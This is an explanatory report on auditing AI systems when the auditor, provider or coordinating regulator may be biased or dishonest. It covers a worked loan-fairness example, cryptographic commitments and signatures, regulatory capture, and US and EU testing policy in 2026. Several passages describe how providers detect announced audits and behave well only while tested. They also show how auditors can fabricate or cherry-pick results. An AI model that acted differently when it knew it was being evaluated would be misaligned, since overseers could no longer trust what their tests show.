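# Auditing AI systems when the auditor cannot be fully trusted

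## What an audit involves and where it depends on the auditor

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against a standard, which may concern accuracy, safety, security or the equal treatment of different groups. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes the call for such audits as a common thread in AI policy, from the European Union's Digital Services Act to a New York City law on hiring software. In an internal audit, employees who took no part in building the system check it for their own company. They get good access, but the audit can end in "audit washing", a false assurance that all is well. External audits, by regulators, journalists, researchers or paid firms, exist partly to avoid that.

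Most writing on external audits focuses on the risk that the company being audited may hide evidence, prepare for the test or change its system afterwards. The auditor may also be biased, careless or secretly working for the company. The people who act on the result are then hardly better off than if the company had audited itself.

### The parties and what they take on trust

The provider is the company or body whose AI system the audit examines. The auditor is the outside party that tests the system, or examines evidence about it, and reports a result. Larger audits often also have a coordinator, who appoints auditors, hands out test questions, combines results or decides what to publish. A relying party is anyone who acts on the result without seeing the evidence, such as a customer, a court, an insurer or the public. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, a regulator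 that tests a system with its own staff and decides how much to publish is both auditor and coordinator.

An ideal auditor is neutral, meaning it neither gains nor loses from the verdict and has no other business with the provider. Many real auditors fall short of this, if only because the provider often pays them.

Every audit also rests on trust assumptions, which are things that must be true of some party or device for the result to hold but that the audit does not check. Better techniques can change these assumptions, but some always remain. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) say in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that their cryptographic audit scheme relocates trust rather than eliminating it.

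*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems into four assurance levels and states what each leaves unchecked. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they gather their own evidence for months, but still assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At the fourth, which the proposal treats as not yet feasible, the only remaining gaps are things like evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. The auditor's honesty is listed as an assumption only at the third level, which is odd because the lower levels depend on it at least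 as much. A single small team may do all the work there, and nobody else sees what it saw.

### A lender with a gap of 0.12

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to approve or refuse loan applications, and a regulator wants to know whether the model treats two groups, A and B, alike. The auditor cannot look inside the model and can only submit applications and record the decisions, which makes this a black-box audit.

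A common measure for such cases is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = P(approved, given group A) − P(approved, given group B)

This lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 48% from group B, a gap of 0.12. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, use a simple rule for the verdict: the system passes if the estimated gap lies between −τ and τ, where the body that commissions the audit chooses the tolerance τ. Here τ is 0.05. The measure is crude because the groups may differ in income or existing debt, and a gap alone does not prove that the lender broke any law. It appeals to auditors because it requires only the model's decisions.

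The auditor does not know the figures 60% and 48% and has to estimate them. Say it draws 1,000 applications from each group at random, in a way that reflects the people who really apply. Chance will push the estimate up or down a little, and the standard error gives the typical size of that push:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The estimate will therefore fall between roughly 0.08 and 0.16 in 95 audits out of 100. The lender passes only if the estimate is 0.05 or less, which is more than three standard errors below the truth and happens less than once in a thousand audits. An honest auditor who asks this many questions will fail this lender almost every time.

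Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² questions to reduce the error to ε, so halving the error takes four times as many questions (Yan and Zhang, 2022, *Active Fairness Auditing*). With only 100 applications per group, the standard error grows to 0.07, and the same lender passes about one time in six by luck.

### Six steps and the openings they give

Researchers divide audits into stages in different ways. *Audit Cards* (2025) has three: design the evaluation, run it, and publish the results. *AI auditing* (2024) has four, and Ojewale and colleagues have seven, from discovering that a harm may exist to public advocacy. Six steps are convenient for judging how much depends on the auditor, because someone makes a different decision at each one. The steps are to set the standard, choose the test questions, obtain answers or evidence, compute the result, report it, and act on it.

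An auditor with a say in the standard can choose one that the provider happens to meet. US employment regulators, for example, have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. This lender would just pass if the rule were applied to loans, since 48 divided by 60 is exactly 0.80. Because the same model fails another reasonable standard, an auditor who chooses between the two after seeing the system can reach either verdict without falsifying any figures.

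The auditor can also skew the result by choosing the test questions. If the auditor submits only applicants with excellent credit records, the model may approve nearly everyone in both groups, and the gap in approval rates almost disappears. The model's answers are genuine, but the sample leaves out the people whom the model treats differently.

While collecting answers, a dishonest auditor can warn the provider, which then behaves well until the test ends. Providers can often adapt without a secret warning because regulators usually declare their audits or make them easy to detect, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently under emissions tests. The provider is also at risk during this step, because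 an auditor with access to a model's internals, its training data or customers' files can copy them for a competitor.

Computing the result takes only arithmetic, and the auditor can easily falsify it. An honest count for the lender would find about 600 approvals in group A and 480 in group B. If the auditor changes 70 of the 2,000 entries, recording refusals in group B as approvals, group B's count rises to 550, the gap falls to 0.05 and the lender passes. An auditor who wants to avoid the work entirely can make up both totals.

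At the reporting stage, the auditor may suppress a finding or phrase it so mildly that readers overlook it. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone has softened or withheld an assessment's negative findings. Selective reporting can mislead even when all the published numbers are true. If the auditor runs ten small audits of the lender, each with 100 applications per group, and publishes only the most favourable, the published audit will pass the lender more than four times out of five. The auditor may also make a false accusation by reporting a large gap at a lender that has none, perhaps to benefit a competitor or out of political hostility.

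Somebody then has to act on the audit's findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability must include sanctions, and an auditor often influences the sanctions too, for instance by certifying that a superficial repair has solved the problem. Before the findings are published, the auditor can also ask the provider for money in return for silence.

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change. Safeguards that cover only the evaluation would not constrain the auditor's other choices.

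### Why an invented audit looks like an honest one

Suppose the lender's auditor tests nothing and writes that the model approved 560 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 520 of 1,000 from group B. The gap in approval rates is 0.04, so the lender passes. A relying party sees four plausible numbers and a verdict that follows from them.

No statistical check on those numbers can expose a careful forger, who can have a computer simulate 1,000 decisions with a 56% chance of approval and another 1,000 with a 52% chance. The totals will then vary exactly as they would in an honest audit of a lender whose true rates were 56% and 52%. To catch the lie, the reader would need to know this lender's true rates, which the audit was meant to find. Biswas and colleagues run into the same difficulty when several auditors pool their counts, because an honest auditor cannot verify another auditor's figures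 without seeing the questions that produced them, and it never sees those questions.

A provider would also struggle to refute an audit that falsely reports its system as unfair. If an auditor publishes a gap of 0.12 for a lender that is actually fair, the lender can produce its own records, but the public then has to choose between the auditor's word and the word of a company with an obvious interest in the result.

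The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC's order, staff copied the working papers of earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened. In all, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke professional standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million between them, without admitting or denying the findings. Investors read the resulting reports for two and a half years, but the evidence of fraud was in the working papers, which ordinary investors never see.

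### What people mean when they say they trust an auditor

Trust in an auditor covers at least three expectations, and people who argue about audits often have different ones in mind. A relying party mainly wants the result to be correct. The provider wants the auditor to keep its model, its training data and its customers' personal details secret. The public wants to hear about the findings, including those that embarrass the provider or the body that ordered the audit.

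An arrangement can meet one of these expectations and fail the others. A strict confidentiality agreement protects the provider's secrets but does nothing to make the verdict correct, and it may make bad results easier to hide. A law that requires auditors to publish every verdict ensures reporting, but the verdicts may be false. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, can support both correctness and secrecy, but it cannot force a lender that fails the audit to disclose the result. So the claim that a design "removes the need to trust the auditor" means little unless its author says which expectation the design covers.

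### Grades of distrust

Audit designers also have to decide how badly they expect the auditor to behave. They rate this on a scale from cryptography, where it applies to anyone who takes part in a joint procedure.

The most favorable assumption about an auditor is that it is honest, meaning that it follows the rules and has no interest in learning anything beyond what the audit requires. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking that a cloud company runs the language model it claims to run, assumes an honest auditor and a company that may cheat to save money. But an honest auditor can still make mistakes, and one that chooses its sample badly can mislead its readers as much as a corrupt one.

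An honest-but-curious auditor follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the information it handles. Cryptographic work on AI audits usually assumes this kind of auditor. Scaramuzza and colleagues do so on the grounds that the auditor has no incentive to forge proofs. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) assume an honest-but-curious auditor and a provider who may break the rules in any way. They add that stronger proof systems would extend their secrecy guarantee to auditors who break the rules. This would keep such an auditor from learning about the model, but would not by itself prevent the auditor from certifying a model that failed.

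A financially motivated auditor cheats when cheating is profitable. Aumann and Lindell (2010) formalized this behavior in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Their "covert" adversary will break any rule but does not want to be caught, which they think describes much of business and politics. A procedure protects against such an adversary with deterrence factor ε if the other parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This only deters cheating, since an adversary who accepts the risk may still succeed.

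How large ε has to be depends on the stakes. Take an auditor who would gain G from an undetected lie and lose L if exposed. Lying has a negative expected return when

ε × L > (1 − ε) × G

To deter a lie, the auditor's loss if caught must exceed the gain if not caught when the chance of detection is one half, and must be more than nine times that gain when the chance is one in ten. A small firm with little reputation to lose and one very large client may therefore find a lie worthwhile under checks that would deter a big firm. The calculation also assumes that the auditor cares about money or standing, which is not true of every auditor.

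A malicious auditor may break any rule to serve its aim, whatever the consequences for itself. It might be acting for a hostile government, or believe so firmly in its cause that it does not fear exposure. Fines offer little protection against such an auditor, so the audit's design has to make lying impossible or make it visible to others in time.

Collusion is secret cooperation between an auditor and the provider, or among auditors. It defeats safeguards that work against each party alone. For example, a provider cannot prepare for secret test questions unless the auditor passes them on. Biswas and colleagues list platform employees, contractors and paid affiliates among those who might collude, along with people who simply benefit from the discrimination. Even their design, which tolerates many auditors working for the provider, assumes that those auditors do not coordinate.

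### Soundness, commitments and signatures

An audit is sound if a system that fails the standard cannot pass, except with small probability. The lender's audit is largely sound as long as the auditor is honest, since a lender with a true gap of 0.12 has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. Soundness is weaker near the tolerance. A lender with a true gap of 0.06 also violates it, but would pass the same test about a third of the time. For this reason, careful definitions of soundness cover only systems that fail by some margin. *IMMACULATE* guarantees that a company that misbehaves on at least 10% of requests will be rejected with high probability, but gives no guarantee for one that cheats less often.

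Soundness protects the relying party from a false pass. The matching property, completeness, means that a system that meets the standard passes, which protects the provider from a false accusation. Both properties are usually proved on the assumption that the auditor follows the procedure. If the lender's auditor can make up the counts, the auditor controls the chance of a wrongful pass, and the figure of one in a thousand no longer applies.

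Two cryptographic tools limit what people can change or deny afterwards. One is a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can later alter it unnoticed. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data and ρ is a random number. The provider publishes com and keeps m and ρ secret. To "open" the commitment later, the provider reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with com. A commitment must be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that no one can feasibly find different data that fits the same com. The random number is needed for hiding. Without it, someone who knew that m was either "pass" or "fail" could run the calculation on both words and see which one matched.

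If the lender commits to its model before the test, it cannot later present a different model as the one that passed. A further check is needed to establish which model handles real applications. The auditor can likewise commit to its list of questions in advance, so that it cannot drop awkward ones after seeing the answers.

A digital signature ties a message to its author. The signer computes it from the message with a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check it. If a single figure in the message changes, the check fails. In Biswas and colleagues' scheme, auditors sign their counts so that anyone who passes them along cannot alter or forge them. A signature also makes it hard to disown a report, which raises the potential loss L for an auditor who cares about money.

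Neither tool shows that a figure was true to begin with. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) proposes storing the output of a fraud-detection model on a blockchain, a shared ledger that resists later changes. It concedes that the ledger preserves whatever someone submits, whether or not it was honestly computed. If the lender's auditor makes up the figures 560 and 520, signs them and publishes a commitment to the file behind them, the relying party learns who vouches for the figures and can check that nobody has altered them since, but still does not know whether anyone ran 2,000 applications through the model.

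## Government regulators and coordinators compared with neutral auditors

If a private auditor might invent its results, one remedy is to have the government do the audit. A regulator can have several advantages over a neutral private auditor. The law may let it demand a company's records or access to its model, while a private auditor has to ask. Its staff have legal duties of secrecy. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. A regulator may also be able to fine the lender or order it to stop using its model. And because taxpayers fund the regulator, it does not need the lender to hire it again next year.

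These powers make a regulator more effective but not neutral, since most governments care a lot about how well their country's AI companies do.

### What may bias a public auditor

The main American example is a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests new models from the leading AI companies. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

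Politicians decide who runs the center. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent head. Nobody has shown that a politician changed one of the center's findings, but a director who can lose the job within a week has good reason to wonder how the administration will react to a finding.

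Governments also want their own industries to win. In September 2025 the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that American AI "dominates". The center's evaluation may well have been right, but a buyer in a third country would still want someone with no interest in American companies' success to repeat it.

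A government that uses AI has a further stake in what an audit finds. The National Security Agency (NSA), which defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, now has a leading role in judging which models are dangerously good at hacking. A bank would take such a finding as a warning, but an intelligence agency may see it as a reason to use the model and may prefer to keep the details secret.

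The center relies on AI companies to explain their models as well as to provide them, because its budget is small and the companies understand their own systems better than anyone else does. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News. Where access is voluntary, a tester who annoys a company may also find it harder to get the next model.

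Officials may also hope to work for the companies they examine. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later left for private law firms tended to enforce the rules more aggressively, perhaps because a tough record demonstrates skill. It is unclear which effect would dominate among AI evaluators.

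### Regulatory capture

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves its industry's interests at the public's expense. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that this is the normal outcome. The state can give an industry benefits that no company can secure for itself, such as subsidies or protection from new competitors. Each company stands to gain a lot from a favorable rule, so it has good reason to lobby. The cost is spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to bother finding out. Politicians respond to those who offer votes and money. On this view, a large AI company might welcome a costly compulsory audit that smaller rivals cannot afford.

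Stigler treated the regulator largely as a single body that supplies what the industry demands. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, separated the regulatory agency from the legislature and asked when the agency would hide what it knows. In their model, a company knows its own costs but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which would let the legislature pay the company less. The agency can conceal this proof but cannot forge it.

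Let R be what the company gains if the agency keeps quiet. The company cannot usually hand over cash, so it offers less direct favors, such as a well-paid job later on. These are inefficient: to give officials a benefit worth one dollar, it has to spend 1 + λ dollars. The most it can offer them is therefore R / (1 + λ), and the legislature can keep the agency honest by paying a reward s for reporting the proof, provided that

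s ≥ R / (1 + λ)

Suppose an AI company would lose $200 million if an agency reported a hazard and delayed a product, and that λ is 3. The company could offer favors worth up to $50 million, and no civil service pays bonuses on that scale. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the legislature should also reduce R, the company's stake in the agency's silence. For AI audits, this might mean responding to a bad finding with a limited repair order first, instead of an immediate ban. Making favors harder to hide would also help, by raising λ.

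The model is optimistic in one respect. Its agency can only suppress evidence, whereas the lender's auditor could make up 2,000 decisions.

Capture can also happen without any favors, as the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX showed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, so Boeing paid the people who checked its designs for the government. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about this software from the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents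 who did certification work for the FAA reported perceiving undue pressure.

Delegation had a sensible rationale, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA's did and flying had become very safe while the practice was in use. When Congress reformed the law in December 2020, it kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf. An AI regulator would also be tempted to let companies do the difficult parts of their own audits, probably more strongly than the FAA was, because it would have had much less time to build expertise.

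### Testing and coordinating

A government that coordinates an audit can determine the verdict without testing the model itself, by choosing the auditors and deciding how to combine their results and what to publish.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example offers mortgages, car loans and personal loans, and a coordinator assigns a different honest auditor to each. They find gaps in approval rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.18. Mortgages and car loans each make up 20% of applications and personal loans make up 60%, with the same mix in both groups, so the overall gap is

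0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.12

The tolerance is 0.05, so the lender should fail. But if the coordinator takes the median of the three results, the gap is 0.04 and the lender passes. The lender also passes if the coordinator denies the personal-loan auditor a license, because the other two results average 0.03. The coordinator can also withhold the failing result and publish the mortgage audit. All three auditors did their work properly and signed accurate figures.

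A coordinator's bias is often harder to detect than a tester's. Someone else can repeat a test, at least in principle, but an auditor who never got a license produces no report to compare with the others. A coordinator can also influence results without asking anyone to alter them. If it renews the licenses of lenient firms and finds fault with strict ones, the strict firms will learn to be lenient or leave.

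AI audits still need a coordinator. Without a licensing body, a firm like BF Borgers, which copied its old working papers and changed the dates, could switch from auditing accounts to auditing AI systems and no one could stop it. A coordinator can limit suspicion by setting the rules for licensing, weighting and publication before any results come in, and by giving written reasons when it rejects an auditor.

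### American federal testing in 2026

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

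Few private auditors get this much access. But the agreements are voluntary, and a new administration can change them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that the center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under the previous president, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) followed on 2 June. It directed several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.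 The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory license for new models.

The order makes the government both a tester and a coordinator. Being chosen as a trusted partner could be worth a lot of money to a company, since early access to a powerful model would help it find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers do. The order's benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could do well on them and still treat loan applicants unfairly or give dangerous advice about pathogens.

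Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. The administration dropped it two weeks before the signing, after industry complaints of overregulation. The change fits Stigler's theory that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates, but it would also make sense if officials sincerely thought three months was too long to hold up a product. We can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

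The detailed rules are in a voluntary framework that the administration finished by its August deadline but did not publish. On the day the White House was due to brief companies, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. It also reported that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

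The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, had written to the president the day before. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and procedures. They also argued that rules shared only with the largest AI companies could help those companies capture the regulator and entrench their position. Small developers cannot prepare for or object to rules they have not seen, even if their competitors helped to shape them.

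Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records (*Complaint*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. Keeping the public from knowing who decides, by what procedure, and whether a company can appeal is much harder to justify. If a model passes under an unpublished framework, people relying on the result learn little more than that some officials did not block it.

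The center has also moved closer to the president. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then the center had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

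Some people see an advantage in the move because an office near the president may get more attention and money. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A tester with more influence can get a dangerous model delayed, but its superiors can also more easily persuade it to keep quiet. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

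### Attacks on the evaluators' neutrality

People also accuse evaluators of bias for political reasons, sometimes without identifying a faulty result. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which suggested that the institute's earlier safety work had been partisan. The administration's critics now make the opposite complaint. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* alleges that the administration has played companies off against one another for favorable treatment and retaliated against AI companies that restricted how customers could use their technology. These allegations are a litigant's description of its opponent, but a company that believed them would hesitate to give the government an unreleased model.

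Such attacks can do damage even if they are false. An evaluator that works in secret cannot answer them, as an open one could, by inviting others to check its methods and data. It can only insist on its integrity, and people who already distrust the government have little reason to accept that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone, without verifiable evidence. The same reasoning applies to the government's tests of those systems.

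### A draft law to license auditors

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would make the center primarily a coordinator of private audits. The center's director would license "independent verification organizations". Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to hire a licensed organisation within a year of the law's passage and again every six months. They would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to their staff and systems. The draft is dated 2 June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

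Several provisions deal with untrustworthy auditors. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. A senior person at the auditor would sign each report and certify that it omits nothing important. The director could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, although the draft does not say that a different auditor must carry them out. State attorneys general could also request the reports, so the director would not be the only official who knew of a bad result.

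The director would nevertheless greatly influence the verdicts. An auditor's plan would have to ensure "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk. A director who expects enormous benefits from AI could therefore approve a lax plan in good faith. The same center would also have a duty to maintain American leadership in AI and speed up AI adoption. If a licensed auditor missed a disaster, the director would have a reason to be slow to revoke its license, because doing so would mean admitting to having approved a bad auditor.

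The draft also weakens the financial penalties that might deter a dishonest auditor. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to developers. An auditor could lose its license, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed its legal duties and the director's guidelines could not be guilty of willful misconduct. These limits reduce L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes its lie, in the earlier calculation of when an auditor benefits from lying. The drafters may have limited liability because a single AI disaster could cost billions of dollars, and few firms would take on the work if they might have to pay for it.

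Audit reports held by the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The public would learn that a developer had hired a licensed auditor but perhaps little else.

### State, city and European rules

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists state bills, federal bills and industry plans among the year's proposals for outside assessment. American laws already in force take different approaches. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor to test the software for bias within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the city does not license auditors, so the employer can choose any firm that meets these conditions. California's SB 53, signed in September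 2025, requires large developers to explain publicly how they use outside evaluators but, as signed, does not require them to hire any.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress extended it. States could still regulate how people use AI, which would probably protect rules like New York's. But a state that distrusted the federal center could not order its own audits of how a company develops a model.

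The European Union's AI Act divides the work among more bodies. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems in use. Notified bodies certify certain products before they go on sale. These are testing organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved and the provider pays.

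The lender's model counts as high-risk under the Act because it judges people's creditworthiness, but the provider assesses such a model itself, with no notified body involved. Outside certification is mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like the lender's.

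This arrangement has a safeguard that the American draft lacks. If a national authority approves a poor notified body, the Commission can investigate and require the authority to act. Apart from the courts, no comparable outside body oversees the Commission's own model tests, and the Commission, too, wants to build up a domestic AI industry.

### Four kinds of auditor and coordinator

Civil-society auditors, such as universities, newspapers and campaign groups, don't depend on the government or on fees from the provider. But they usually have only the access the public has, and their donors may prefer alarming results. The table compares them with the other bodies.

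| | Powers | Funding | Likely bias | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that tests | Can compel access and impose penalties if the law allows; can use classified knowledge | Taxes | Political direction; national industry; its own use of AI | Courts, legislature and voters, if they can see the evidence |
| Licensing coordinator | Decides who may audit, and often what the public sees | Taxes and license fees | Prefers auditors who suit its policy; reluctant to admit that it licensed a bad one | Courts, legislature, rejected applicants, a higher authority |
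| Hired firm | Whatever access the contract or the law provides | The provider's fees | Wants the provider to hire it again | Licensing body, later auditors, courts |
| Civil-society auditor | Public access, plus whatever the provider allows | Grants, donations, sales | Donors' causes; rewards for striking findings | The provider, and anyone who can repeat the test |

### The case for government testing

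Some tests need knowledge that only a government has. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a nuclear weapon, the tester must know which details are hard to find and which are in textbooks, and governments classify much of that information. Officials can give a private auditor a security clearance, but then the government decides who may do the audit, which makes it the coordinator.

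A government can also force a company to cooperate if the law gives it that power. A neutral university team may be trustworthy and still learn nothing because the provider declines its requests. The European Commission has the power to compel cooperation, but the American center tests by agreement. The safety pact that Trump sought from AI companies in September is also voluntary.

The democratic argument for government oversight is that officials answer to elected politicians, whom voters can remove, while voters have no such power over an audit firm or a foundation. ABC News points to car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, analyze the results and publish them. Few people worry that the crash tests are political, even though the US government has at times had a large stake in the country's car industry. People can compare the published results with what happens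 on the road.

Publication makes that comparison possible. The government could keep its test questions secret and still announce who designates a model, how many models it has tested, whether any failed and what happened next. Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the American center, would go further and have the federal government establish public, standardized testing tools, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Universities and rival companies could then run the same tests as the government, and people would have to take officials at their word only on the classified questions.

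## Auditors that the company selects, pays or admits

Governments test some AI models, but outside government, the company under audit usually picks its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this in saying that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that they select.

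The auditor's fee is probably the main problem when the audit covers an ordinary product like the lender's model. With the most advanced AI systems, the company's control over who is admitted matters at least as much, because nobody can examine an unreleased model or its training records without the company's permission. Some of the auditors that companies have recently admitted take no payment. They are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company under negotiated access.

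### Influence without a bribe

A fee can bias an auditor even if it stays the same whatever the auditor finds. Suppose the lender's auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each yearly audit, and that a lender that keeps passing rehires the firm nine times out of ten. A firm that wins the next contract can then expect to do ten more audits on average, worth

$200,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $2 million

If a failing verdict would lower the chance of winning that contract from 0.9 to 0.5, an honest report costs the auditor

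(0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million = $800,000

That is four times its profit on the audit. The auditor is therefore under pressure to report a pass even if that result is wrong, since passing the client is the easiest way to keep it.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Such a rule prevents a bonus for a passing result, but the lender's auditor would still risk losing the $800,000.

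An auditor that takes no money from the company may still want access again. A research group that studies the newest models has little to offer its donors or staff without access to them. To keep that access, it can leave out a finding that the evidence only partly supports, which it might have published about a company it never expected to audit again. The public then learns less than it should, even if every sentence in the report is correct.

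The provider can also narrow the audit's scope. If the lender gives the auditor only its mortgage decisions, an honest auditor will report a gap of 0.02 and never see the personal loans, where the gap is 0.18. The figure is correct for mortgages, but a relying party who assumes it covers all the lender's loans will be misled.

A right to review the report before publication is useful because it lets the provider remove trade secrets and correct mistakes. But the provider could also use it to keep findings from the public, since it can claim that almost any embarrassing finding is confidential.

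Job offers can make an evaluator less trustworthy in two ways. An evaluator who hopes to work for the provider has a reason to go easy on it, and one who leaves for a competitor takes along what they learned about the provider's systems. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers reached opposite conclusions about whether the hope of a job makes people more lenient.

Money can also influence an auditor indirectly. If a donor funds the auditor and owns shares in the provider, the auditor knows that its verdict could affect the donor's wealth, even if nobody mentions it. If a competitor owns a stake in the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to find fault, and the provider has reason to worry about its secrets.

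### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four safety commitments but no dates. They accepted dates in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

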